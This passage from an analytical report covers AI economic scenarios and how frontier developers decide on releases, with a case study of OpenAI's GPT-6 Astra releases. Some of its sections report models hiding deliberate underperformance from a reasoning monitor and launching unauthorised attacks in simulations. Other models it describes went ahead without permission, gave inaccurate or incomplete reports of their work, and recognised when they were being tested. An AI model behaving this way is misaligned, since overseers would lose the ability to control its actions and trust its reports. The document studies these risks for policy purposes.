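The first formula gives the same result whether AI replaces workers or helps them, but the difference matters a great deal to workers. When a firm automates a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the firm saves very little. In the extreme scenario, where AI does 90% of its work without a person, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra GDP goes to capital. Office workers and professionals together earn 31% less than they would have,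 and other workers gain about as much as this group loses.

These results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital and how quickly the wages of office workers and professionals adjust, two assumptions that have little to do with AI. Over the values that Korinek and colleagues tried for the first assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario ranges from 9% below its path without AI to 30% above it. If the wages of office workers and professionals fall freely, they drop by more than 42% and unemployment in the group is 2.6%. If their wages hardly move, it reaches 24%. The paper's middle figure of 17.9% therefore depends on a guess about how employers set pay.

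A less dramatic combination of assumptions could be worse for workers relative to the gains. In this case, AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but mostly replaces people, creates no new tasks and arrives when capital is scarce. GDP is still 7.2% higher, but keeping the incomes of office workers and professionals on their earlier path would take 84% of that gain. Economists call this "so-so" automation because it displaces many people for a small saving.

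Faster research adds very little to the totals in this model. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, so if AI makes GDP 5% larger, research gets 5% more resources. That raises annual productivity growth from 1% to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. It would eventually be about 10% larger, but that would take decades.

The result is small largely because the model leaves out most of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, which then automates more research. Korinek and colleagues say their figure is probably a lower bound. If AI instead doubled the usual 1% annual growth in productivity for the three years before 2030, productivity would rise by another 3%, about as much as all the automation in the substantial scenario contributes. Physical experiments and other bottlenecks could prevent this. But because the model excludes most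 of the effect of automated AI research, its small result isn't evidence that such research won't arrive soon.

### What the World Bank and the IMF varied

The World Bank started from a different question, whether AI could reverse the long slowdown in the world economy. By its estimate, the sustainable rate of global growth has fallen from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to about 2.2% this decade. It tried three additions to annual productivity growth from 2026 to 2039:

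- 0.6 points, the midpoint of published estimates;
- 1 point, a more optimistic view;
- about 1.9 points, which would match the best decade of productivity growth on record in any economy.

The first would leave growth below its average in the 2000s, but the last would raise it above that average. For comparison, electricity may have added 0.9 percentage points a year in Europe once industry had widely adopted it, and computers and the internet added about 0.5.

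Compounded over 14 years, the smallest addition raises output about 9% above the World Bank's baseline and the largest about 30%. The most transformative scenario in this set therefore takes until 2039 to produce roughly the gain that the extreme scenario for the United States produces by 2030, so people who call both "transformative" may have very different speeds in mind. The World Bank also applies the same gain to rich and poor countries, which it admits is optimistic for places with little internet access and few data centres.

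The IMF's exercise used almost no numbers. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 workshop where about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts discussed two scenarios. Both assumed that AI would match human experts within five years, much sooner than most economists forecast, and they differed only in how quickly society adopted it. Under "baseline diffusion", regulation, job protection and public hostility slow adoption, and in 2027 investors lose confidence in the returns. Under "runaway diffusion", AI spreads with few restrictions and some firms operate with no employees.

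Holding capability fixed is useful because any difference between the two scenarios must then come from adoption. Taylor wanted the Bank of England's scenarios to separate capability from adoption in the same way. However, the workshop produced no findings about a world in which capability slows down. "Baseline" is also an odd name, since Barhoumi and colleagues argue that there is no single baseline future for AI.

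The groups first discussed each scenario under existing policies and then asked how governments might respond. They expected productivity to rise in both, especially under runaway diffusion, but they also expected problems before the gains arrived. Governments could lose income tax while paying out more in benefits, and banks could lose money if households that had lost their jobs stopped repaying loans. The IMF quantified AI scenarios in October 2026, and in the worst one, global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. These estimates are a useful comparison because AI only ever adds to GDP in the scenarios of the World Bank and of Korinek and colleagues, who leave out financial crises.

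### Five British scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, covers much more than the economy. It is meant to help officials test policies of every kind, from employment to defence.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Firms limit its use, few people lose their jobs and security measures contain most harms. |
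| Open Frontier | The same | Open models nearly catch up with closed ones, which spreads both opportunity and misuse. |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, people stay involved in most work and many new jobs appear. |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Automation displaces many office workers and professionals, and most profits go abroad. |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Growth is strong, but rival countries neglect safety and AI systems with hidden goals control critical services. |

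The method dates from 2023, when the office made its first set of scenarios. It chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It then compared every pair of outcomes and dropped the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely.

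For the 2026 set, the office made job displacement a sixth uncertainty. It had been part of adoption, which mixed up how much people use AI with what it does to their jobs. The office can now distinguish the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, which have similar technology but very different labour markets.

The slowest scenario has also changed and now assumes more progress. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), written in 2023, the slowest was "AI Disappoints", in which capabilities improve only somewhat and investors look elsewhere. The slowest in the new set is "Slow Burn", in which AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, with progress slowing only after 2028. The new set therefore has no scenario in which AI stays roughly where it was in 2026. This may well be realistic, but an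 official who wants to test a policy against an early stall will have to write that scenario separately.

The first set deliberately contained no mostly favourable scenario, partly because experts thought that good outcomes would need government action. Augmented Growth, which is entirely new, makes the second set more balanced. Both sets assume that the British government introduces no policies in response to AI, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. Each scenario is therefore a counterfactual for assessing the impact of British policy. It isn't a forecast, because the Government Office for Science considers it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

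### Scenarios without likelihoods

None of these sets gives probabilities for its scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports probabilities from a survey of academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy and members of the public, run from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US growth of only 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. Economists put the chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress at 14%.

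| | Horizon | What varies | Results | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | 2030 | Capability, adoption, savings and disruption to jobs | US growth of 2.4% to 15.4% a year | None |
| World Bank | 2039 | Productivity growth | Global output about 9% to 30% above its baseline | None |
| Barhoumi and colleagues | Five years | Speed of adoption | In words | None |
| Government Office for Science | 2030 | Six uncertainties | In words | None |
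| Karger and colleagues | 2030 and later | Respondents' own views | Median US growth of 2.5% a year | Yes |

There are good reasons to leave probabilities out. A scenario such as Open Frontier combines particular outcomes for six uncertainties, so it has almost no chance of occurring exactly as described. The British scenarios also overlap, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of each, so their probabilities wouldn't add up to 100%. The probabilities would also be conditional on the British government doing nothing, which would make them of little use for predicting what will happen.

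Another reason not to assign probabilities is that if the office gave one scenario a 60% chance, many departments would probably plan for it and ignore the others, which the exercise is meant to prevent. Barhoumi and colleagues similarly argue that policy should work reasonably well across many futures, including ones few people expect.

But a department with a limited budget still has to decide which preparations to pay for. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £2 billion to set up and would save £20 billion if AI displaced office workers on a large scale. The scheme is worth its cost if the chance of that displacement is above 10%. An official who has only five scenarios can't tell whether the chance is that high, and may resort to counting them. Two of the five involve widespread displacement, which might suggest 40%, but experts voted for the scenarios they found informative, so that share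 doesn't measure probability.

Leaving out probabilities also hides how much the rare cases contribute. Take the three American scenarios and suppose, purely for illustration, that the modest one has a 60% chance, the substantial one 26% and the extreme one 14%. The expected gain in GDP is then:

0.60 × 1.6% + 0.26 × 8.3% + 0.14 × 32.4% ≈ 7.7%

More than half of this comes from the least likely scenario. A reader who took the modest scenario as the forecast would expect a gain of 1.6%.

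Scenario reports that don't assign likelihoods also tend to imply them through their wording. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside its scope, but it states in its key findings that a few companies are "expected" to keep dominating frontier AI until 2030. In Open Frontier, one of its five scenarios, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The office has therefore told readers that this scenario is unlikely, but not how unlikely. Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to learn from, because nobody can show in 2030 that they were wrong.

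Some of this dispute would disappear if experts gave probabilities for clear-cut outcomes rather than whole scenarios. The three capability levels in the British set don't overlap much, so a panel could assign a probability to each and leave the scenarios as they are. Adrian and colleagues proposed a similar division of labour for central banks. Probabilities for capability would not settle the larger disagreement. Karger and colleagues found that experts differ mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. The panel would also need to be asked about growth and jobs at each capability level.

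The answer seems to depend on how one asks the question. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, but asked about the inputs to growth, such as what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it. When they ran each person's answers through their model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, about the same as in the substantial scenario. The members of the public whom Karger and colleagues asked directly about growth gave a median of 2.5%, close to the modest scenario. The two surveys had different samples and dates, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the public may hold beliefs that imply rapid growth in the model without expecting such growth. Either people haven't worked out what their beliefs imply, or they are allowing for bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

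Waiting to see which scenario is unfolding would help with policies that can be delayed, but it might leave a government little time to prepare for that scenario. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity were rising. In the model, however, the scenarios hardly diverge before 2028, and an unrelated recession could hide the early differences in growth and unemployment data.

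### The share of one release

All these sets assess AI as a whole, and most compare it with an economy that has no AI, or none of its gains. A release decision needs a comparison with an economy that has every other model except the new one. The payoff table for the hacking model counted only repairs and attacks, although a general-purpose model would also help accountants, programmers and many others. The developer might reasonably want to add that benefit to general release. To do so, it would have to assume:

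1. what share of all AI use the new model will take;
2. what its users would have used otherwise;
3. how much more it saves on their tasks, and which tasks it makes possible for the first time;
4. how long it will be before an equivalent arrives.

This example uses a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one. AI does 1.4% of its tasks, the mid-2026 starting point used by Korinek and colleagues. The new model takes a fifth of this use and saves 0.40 per task, compared with 0.35 for the next-best model. The new model can also do another 0.05% of the economy's tasks, which no earlier model could do. An equivalent model becomes available after four months. These last figures are invented, and the calculation ignores any extra investment.

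| Comparison | Benefit in the first year |
|---|---|
| The model's share of existing use, compared with no AI | $20 billion |
| The same use, compared with the next-best model for a full year | $2.5 billion |
| The same, but only until an equivalent arrives | $0.8 billion |
| The same, plus the new tasks for four months | $2 billion |

The first row multiplies 0.6 × 1.4% × 20% × 0.40 by the size of the economy, which amounts to taking the model's market share of an economy-wide estimate. The result is ten times the final figure. The new tasks contribute more than the improvement on old ones, even though they involve much less work, because without the new model people would do them with no AI at all.

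The difference is large enough to reverse the release decision. With the mild and central scenarios equally likely, general release was better than limited release only if the severe scenario's probability was below about 5.5%. That limit rises to 9% if the developer adds $2 billion to the value of general release in every scenario, and to 42% if it adds $20 billion.

Forecasts should also measure benefits and harms against the same counterfactual. The developer's central forecast counted only the 4 units of marginal harm. Comparing that figure with the full $20 billion of benefit would be inconsistent, because it would assume that criminals could switch to a rival's model but accountants could not. The mistake is easy to make because the available estimates of harm often cover one kind of misuse, while the estimates of benefit cover the whole of AI.

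As with marginal harms, the figures that developers calculate separately will add up to far less than the total effect. A regulator considering a limit on all frontier releases should therefore compare whole scenarios, as these sets are designed to allow.

Even with perfect data, some of the total would have no single cause. Between the modest and substantial scenarios, the tasks AI can affect rise from 20% to 30% of all tasks, and the share of those tasks done with AI rises from 20% to 40%. Work done with AI then rises from 4% to 12% of all tasks. Better models alone would have added 2 points, and wider adoption alone would have added 4. The remaining 2 points need both, so the formula gives no basis for crediting them to a developer's models rather than to the customers who reorganised their offices.

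Job losses are even harder to divide among releases, because the effect of each release depends on what came before it. Unemployment rises by about 0.09 percentage points for each additional percentage point of tasks done with AI between the modest and substantial scenarios, and by about 0.4 between the substantial and extreme scenarios. Part of this difference arises because displaced workers are also assumed to have more difficulty changing occupation in the extreme scenario. But the labour market can plausibly absorb a few displaced workers more easily than millions at once. Two identical releases could then have quite different effects on unemployment, and assigning each an average share would overstate the effect of the earlier one and understate that of the later one.

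A release might also matter by making one scenario more likely than another. If the developer published its weights, for example, it might push the world towards Open Frontier. The effect would be:

change in the scenario's probability × difference between the scenarios

If a release raised the chance of the extreme American scenario by half a percentage point and lowered the chance of the substantial one by the same amount, the expected gain would be large. GDP in 2030 differs by 24 points between the two scenarios, so the gain would be 0.12% of GDP, or $36 billion in that year for an economy of $30 trillion. The model's direct use adds only $2 billion. But nobody could measure a shift of half a point, and a developer could double the estimated benefit by assuming a full point. A critic could use the same method to estimate an equally large harm from Take-Off.

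## Using the assessment in a release decision

A developer might release the hacking model because its capabilities fall below a set level, because the risk left after safeguards seems acceptable, or because the benefits outweigh the harms. Even a complete assessment can support different decisions under these three approaches, and companies don't always make clear which one they are using.

### Thresholds, acceptable risk and net benefit

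A capability threshold is the easiest rule to apply because it needs only test results. The developer's threshold is a 10% chance that the model can break into a well-defended hospital network, and applying it doesn't require estimating the number of criminal gangs or the value of repairs. A model that crosses the threshold can usually still be released with the safeguards required at that level, but somebody has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

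The developer should judge the remaining risk against a criterion it set in advance. For example, it might accept an option only if the chance of losing more than $20 billion in a year is below 1%. In the payoff table, only general release in the severe scenario loses that much. If that scenario has a 3% chance, general release fails the criterion. Limited release and holding back both pass, so the developer needs another reason to choose between them.

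Weighing benefits against harms favours general release, which the criterion forbids. At the same 3%, general release is worth $5.5 billion and limited release $4.1 billion. Neither calculation is wrong. They differ because the criterion limits the chance of a disaster however valuable the repairs are, whereas enough repairs can justify any risk when benefits are weighed against harms.

International standards differ on this too. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO 31000, a general standard, defines risk broadly enough to include opportunities, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, counts only the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety standard for frontier AI because the main aim is to protect people. This is reasonable, provided harm includes attacks the model's repairs would have prevented.

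### What developers have to produce

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a full impact assessment. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their most capable models, signatories must write risk scenarios, model how harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. They must then compare the results with their own acceptance criteria, leaving a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities.

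Before putting the model on the European market, the developer sends a model report to the EU's AI Office. In it, the developer must explain why the risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could serve as triggers for changing course. The code's weak point is that it lets the developer estimate the risk with a single word such as "moderate" instead of a probability distribution.

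California's law, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't prescribe an assessment method or require the state to approve the release.

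New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version largely follows California's approach.

Developers also have their own policies. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around regular risk reports, which cover what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains overall. In an earlier pilot report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. This is a kind of central estimate, but it can't be used to calculate an expected loss because it isn't a numerical probability.

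OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for hacking, biological and chemical threats, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it still used the existing thresholds for the releases described below.

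| | Central case | Adverse case | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | An estimate for each risk, in numbers or words | Yes, as risk scenarios | Optional, but with a safety margin |
| California and New York laws | Not required | Catastrophic risks, but no set scenarios | Not required |
| Anthropic's risk reports | An overall judgement, mostly in words | Yes, as descriptions of possible threats | Not required |
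| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not required | Yes, as threat scenarios | Not required |

All of these focus on the adverse case. Someone reading the resulting documents could learn a lot about how a model might cause a disaster, but much less about how much harm to expect in an ordinary year. They also assess a release the developer already has in mind. None requires the developer to compare that release with a more limited one, or to estimate what would happen without it.

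### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's first announcement about Astra's hacking ability came on 7 August 2026, four weeks before the release. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company explained that it had decided the previous night that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

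- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted on a few days of tests rather than wait for a firmer result. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. This seems a sensible response to a finding of "cannot rule out", because a short pause does fairly little harm if the alarm is false, and the company can end it at any time.

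OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, but this result was less impressive than it looked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after the period covered by Astra's training. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

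Human experts then gave Astra real targets but no ideas about how to attack them. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

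The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these failures to argue for the lower level. Instead it chose the higher one, which committed it to more expensive safeguards and makes the classification more believable.

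OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. It considered attacks by malicious users and attacks that Astra might launch without being told to. Its three adverse cases were a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort that attackers need. The published account gives no probabilities for these cases and no central estimate of harm. A fuller internal report went to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

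OpenAI did publish ranges for some test results. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, with a 95% interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Even at Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. But the test covers only the model's own refusals, and in use OpenAI adds filters that can block a harmful answer. Four outside organisations attacked the combined system and found no serious way around it. OpenAI's own automated searches found some, which it then addressed.

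Monitoring was meant to catch Astra if it acted without permission, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes on one test, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra did this on instruction, so the result shows that it can hide poor performance, not that it tends to.

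Tests of that tendency conflict. In a simulation based on the July break-in at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding computer systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found the opposite order in a different simulation, where Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation. Astra may also have completed more attacks because it is better at hacking. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a zero on one test as evidence of good behaviour everywhere. On 9 September OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card.

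### One model with several levels of access

OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September but reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers and, later, for approved defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. The developer of the hacking model could likewise combine general and limited release by giving each group the same model behind different filters.

The system card reports how much difference the filters make. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a test exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous, with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. For simulated attacks on a client's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. These figures are among the most useful in the document for filling in a payoff table, because they measure how much defensive work the filters block in the public version. They don't measure how many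 flaws defenders would repair or how many criminals the filters would stop.

The safeguards also have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Constantin puts the extra computing for the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI therefore considered both benefits and drawbacks, but it published no calculation that combines them. It seems to have based the decision mainly on a judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

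The release also came only 27 days after the first announcement. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that under this kind of time pressure, a long safety document no longer proves that the decision-makers understand it, especially if AI helped to write it. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and that they list what they don't understand. For the hacking model, an assessor might ask the chief executive which option would be best if hospitals took twice as long to patch. The researchers applied the method to a fictional robotics company but didn't try the tests on real decision-makers.

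### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the reasons. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Such persistence is useful in an agent that works alone, but it may also make the model more likely to overstep its instructions.

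OpenAI's two decisions are consistent only if the capability threshold doesn't decide whether to release a model. The company released GPT-6 Astra with strong safeguards even though it crossed the most serious hacking threshold, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain also says that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off. A bar differs from a trade-off because it is a minimum that no gain in usefulness can offset.

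Holding back also had fairly small downsides in this case. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they missed only the improvement from one version to the next, and not for long. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months later.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows why the bar for release should be a number. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model took control of its target in 53.5% of attempts on a test of recent browser flaws, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits so far that the new model is less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work. But the new model was also more likely to leave out obstacles when it reported on its work, which seems similar to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1.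 Because the bar was described in words, outsiders can't tell whether the fault was milder this time or OpenAI accepted more of it.

thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, makes a further criticism. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour, but it showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. An unchanged score could therefore hide worse behaviour in use. A release criterion based on those scores would then become easier to pass with each new version.

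Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision on GPT-6.1 but objects to a private company making it. The American laws described above require developers to disclose their reasoning but still leave the release decision to them.

### What a trial is worth

A developer can begin with a limited release, see what happens and then decide again, rather than choosing once for the whole year. OpenAI does something like this with its specialised hacking models. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers and, on the same day, opened the previous version to everyone approved for that tier, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026).

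The payoff table can show what such a trial is worth. Suppose that the severe scenario has a 10% chance, the mild and central scenarios are equally likely, and all gains and losses arrive evenly over the year. Without a trial, the values in billions of dollars are:

general release now = 0.9 × 7.5 − 0.1 × 60 = 0.75

limited release all year = 0.9 × 4.5 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.25

Now suppose that three months of limited release reveal which scenario is true. In the mild and central scenarios, the developer moves to general release for the other nine months. In the severe scenario, it withdraws the model. This gives:

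trial = ¼ × 3.25 + ¾ × (0.9 × 7.5 − 0.1 × 2) ≈ 5.7

The trial is worth about $2.5 billion more than the best option without one. Most of the gain comes from the nine cases in ten in which general release turns out to be safe and the developer can go ahead with it after the trial.

A real trial can miss the severe scenario. The developer would then choose general release and lose $45 billion over the nine months, instead of $1.5 billion. Since the scenario has a 10% chance, the value becomes:

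trial ≈ 5.7 − 4.35 × chance of missing the severe scenario

If the chance of a miss is above about 57%, the developer would do better to keep the release limited all year. Keeping it limited after a clean trial but withdrawing the model after a bad one would be better than general release once that chance reaches about 52%.

A miss rate that high is quite possible. In the severe scenario, four vetted accounts leak to criminals during the year. If the leaks happen at random times, there is a 32% chance that none happens in the first three months, which lowers the trial's value to $4.3 billion. If the developer notices only half the leaks, the chance of seeing none in that period rises to 59%, and the trial is no longer worth running. Spending more on detecting leaks could therefore matter more than running a longer list of tests before release.

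False alarms reduce the trial's value by another $0.4 billion if the developer notices every leak. One account leaks in the central scenario too, and that leak has a 25% chance of happening during the trial. If the developer then withdraws the model for the rest of the year, it gives up $3.75 billion of benefits.

The calculation also makes the trial look better than it is by assuming that losses arrive evenly. A self-spreading attack in the second month would do its damage before the developer had decided anything. Vetted users also have no reason to attack the public filters, so a trial without incidents provides little evidence about whether the filters would hold. General release depends on those filters, so the developer should pay testers to attack them during the same three months.

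Rivals can also make waiting less valuable. If one releases an equally capable model in the fourth month, criminals can use it regardless of what the developer has learned. The trial's result would then arrive just as it stopped mattering much, although defenders would have had three months to make repairs.

### Why downloadable weights are different

The value of the trial depends on being able to act on the result. Suppose the developer skips the limited stage and gives everyone access on its own servers, but notices the severe scenario after three months and shuts the model down:

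general release with a shutdown = ¼ × 0.75 + ¾ × (0.9 × 7.5 − 0.1 × 2) = 5.1

Suppose that publishing the weights would bring the same benefits and harms as general release. The developer would learn the same thing after three months but could not recall the copies, so publishing is worth only $0.75 billion. The $4.35 billion difference between the two options is the value of being able to stop the release.

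The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in a 1974 paper about developing natural areas. When more information is coming, a reversible choice is worth more than its expected payoff, even to people who don't mind risk. Comparing the options only by their average results would leave out this extra value, because general release on the developer's servers and publication of the weights would both score 0.75.

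The real gap could be smaller or larger. A shutdown doesn't take back exploits that criminals already have, so stopping is worth less than calculated. But anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals and run it without the developer's filters, so the losses would probably be higher than under general release.

Downloadable weights also have benefits that hosted access lacks. A hospital could run the model on its own machines without sending its code to anyone, and no company could later withdraw the model or raise its price. On these figures, the benefits would have to be worth more than $4.35 billion a year to make up for the lost ability to stop. They might be for a less dangerous model, because the ability to stop would be worth only about $0.4 billion if the severe scenario had a 1% chance instead of 10%.

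A developer that wants to publish the weights can still run a limited trial first. But the trial has to be much more reliable, because it is the last point at which a bad result can change the outcome. It also has to cover uses that hosted access doesn't allow, such as training the model further on a collection of past attacks. A trial with vetted users on the developer's servers would not show what happens when criminals do that.

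## Five reasons the assessments fail, and the replies

A sceptic could accept every calculation for the hacking model and still argue that such assessments can't guide decisions about frontier AI. The argument has five premises:

1. All the scenarios can share one wrong assumption.
2. The assessor often has a stake in the result.
3. A published forecast can change the outcome.
4. Forecasters have underestimated AI.
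5. The harm can arise outside the decision that the developer is assessing.

There are good examples of all five faults, but the examples don't establish the sceptic's conclusion on their own, because every way of making decisions sometimes goes wrong. The sceptic also has to show that developers can't repair these faults, or that they would decide better by some other method.

### One inflation path in three scenarios

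In July 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, the Office for Budget Responsibility had to project Britain's public finances. It had prepared its March forecast before anyone understood the pandemic's scale, so it wrote three scenarios instead.

| | Upside | Central | Downside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output regains its earlier peak | Early 2021 | End of 2022 | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Lasting economic damage | None | Some | More |
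| Inflation | Same path | Same path | Same path |

The Office for Budget Responsibility expected the pandemic to depress both demand and supply, so it saw little reason for prices to rise sharply. But demand recovered quickly, supply bottlenecks spread around the world, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. According to the office's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), prices rose by 23.8% over the five years to 2024–25, compared with 7.7% in the scenarios.

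As a share of GDP, the borrowing forecast was much closer. The central scenario put borrowing at around 5% in the later years, and it was 5.2% in 2024–25. Spending was £216 billion above the central scenario, but receipts were £180 billion above it, so the two errors largely offset each other. Inflation raised benefits and debt interest, but it also raised wages and therefore income tax. The forecast was less accurate in cash terms, because the Office for Budget Responsibility had projected borrowing of £116 billion and the government borrowed £152 billion. The percentages are closer partly because inflation also increased GDP in cash terms.

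The office's later forecasts for the same year were less accurate. It forecast £85 billion in March 2023 and £87 billion in March 2024. The 2024 forecast was almost exactly right on receipts but £64 billion too low on spending, so no error in receipts offset the error in spending. A correct total can hide errors in a developer's forecast too. If twice as many gangs as forecast used the hacking model but each made half as many attempts, the forecast of harm would look accurate even though two of its inputs were badly wrong.

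Adding scenarios doesn't protect against an error in an assumption they all share. If that assumption has a 30% chance of being wrong, there is a 30% chance that every scenario is wrong about it, however many the assessor writes. Taylor warns that a mistake in a central bank's main forecast can likewise spread to every scenario that starts from it.

An assessor can find many shared assumptions by listing inputs in rows and scenarios in columns, as in the table above, and looking for rows in which every entry is the same. The office could have tried an inflation rate of 5% without foreseeing the energy shock of 2022, which it reasonably argues it could not have foreseen. In the payoff table for the hacking model, the attackers are always criminals who want money and have some reason to restore a hospital's systems once it pays. The developer could add a scenario in which the attackers only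 want to destroy the systems.

This check covers only the inputs somebody has written down, so some shared mistakes will remain. These justify caution even when one option looks best in every scenario, but they are a weak reason to stop writing scenarios.

### The Treasury and the referendum

The British government wanted voters to choose to stay in the European Union in the June 2016 referendum. A month before the vote, its finance ministry, HM Treasury, published two scenarios for the first two years after a vote to leave. *Britain to enter recession with 500,000 UK jobs lost* gives the largest effects the Treasury expected in that period, compared with a vote to remain.

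| | Shock | Severe shock |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | −3.6% | −6.0% |
| People unemployed | +520,000 | +820,000 |
| House prices | −10% | −18% |
| Value of the pound | −12% | −15% |

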